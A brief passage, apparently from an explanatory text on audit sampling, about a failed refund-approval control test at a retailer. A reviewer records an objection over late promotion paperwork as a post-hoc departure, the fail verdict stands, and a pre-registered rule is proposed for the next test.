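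The first reviewer still thinks the result is unfair, since the supervisor had the authority to approve refunds and only the paperwork was late. As the specification allows, the reviewer records this in the report as a departure proposed after seeing the results, and adds what the outcome would have been if the supervisor's approval had been accepted: three failures, an upper bound just under 5% and a pass. The verdict remains a fail, and staff start releasing large refunds by hand. For the next test, the retailer can register a rule that accepts approvals from anyone whose promotion was on file by the payment date. The rule would apply to refunds paid from then on.
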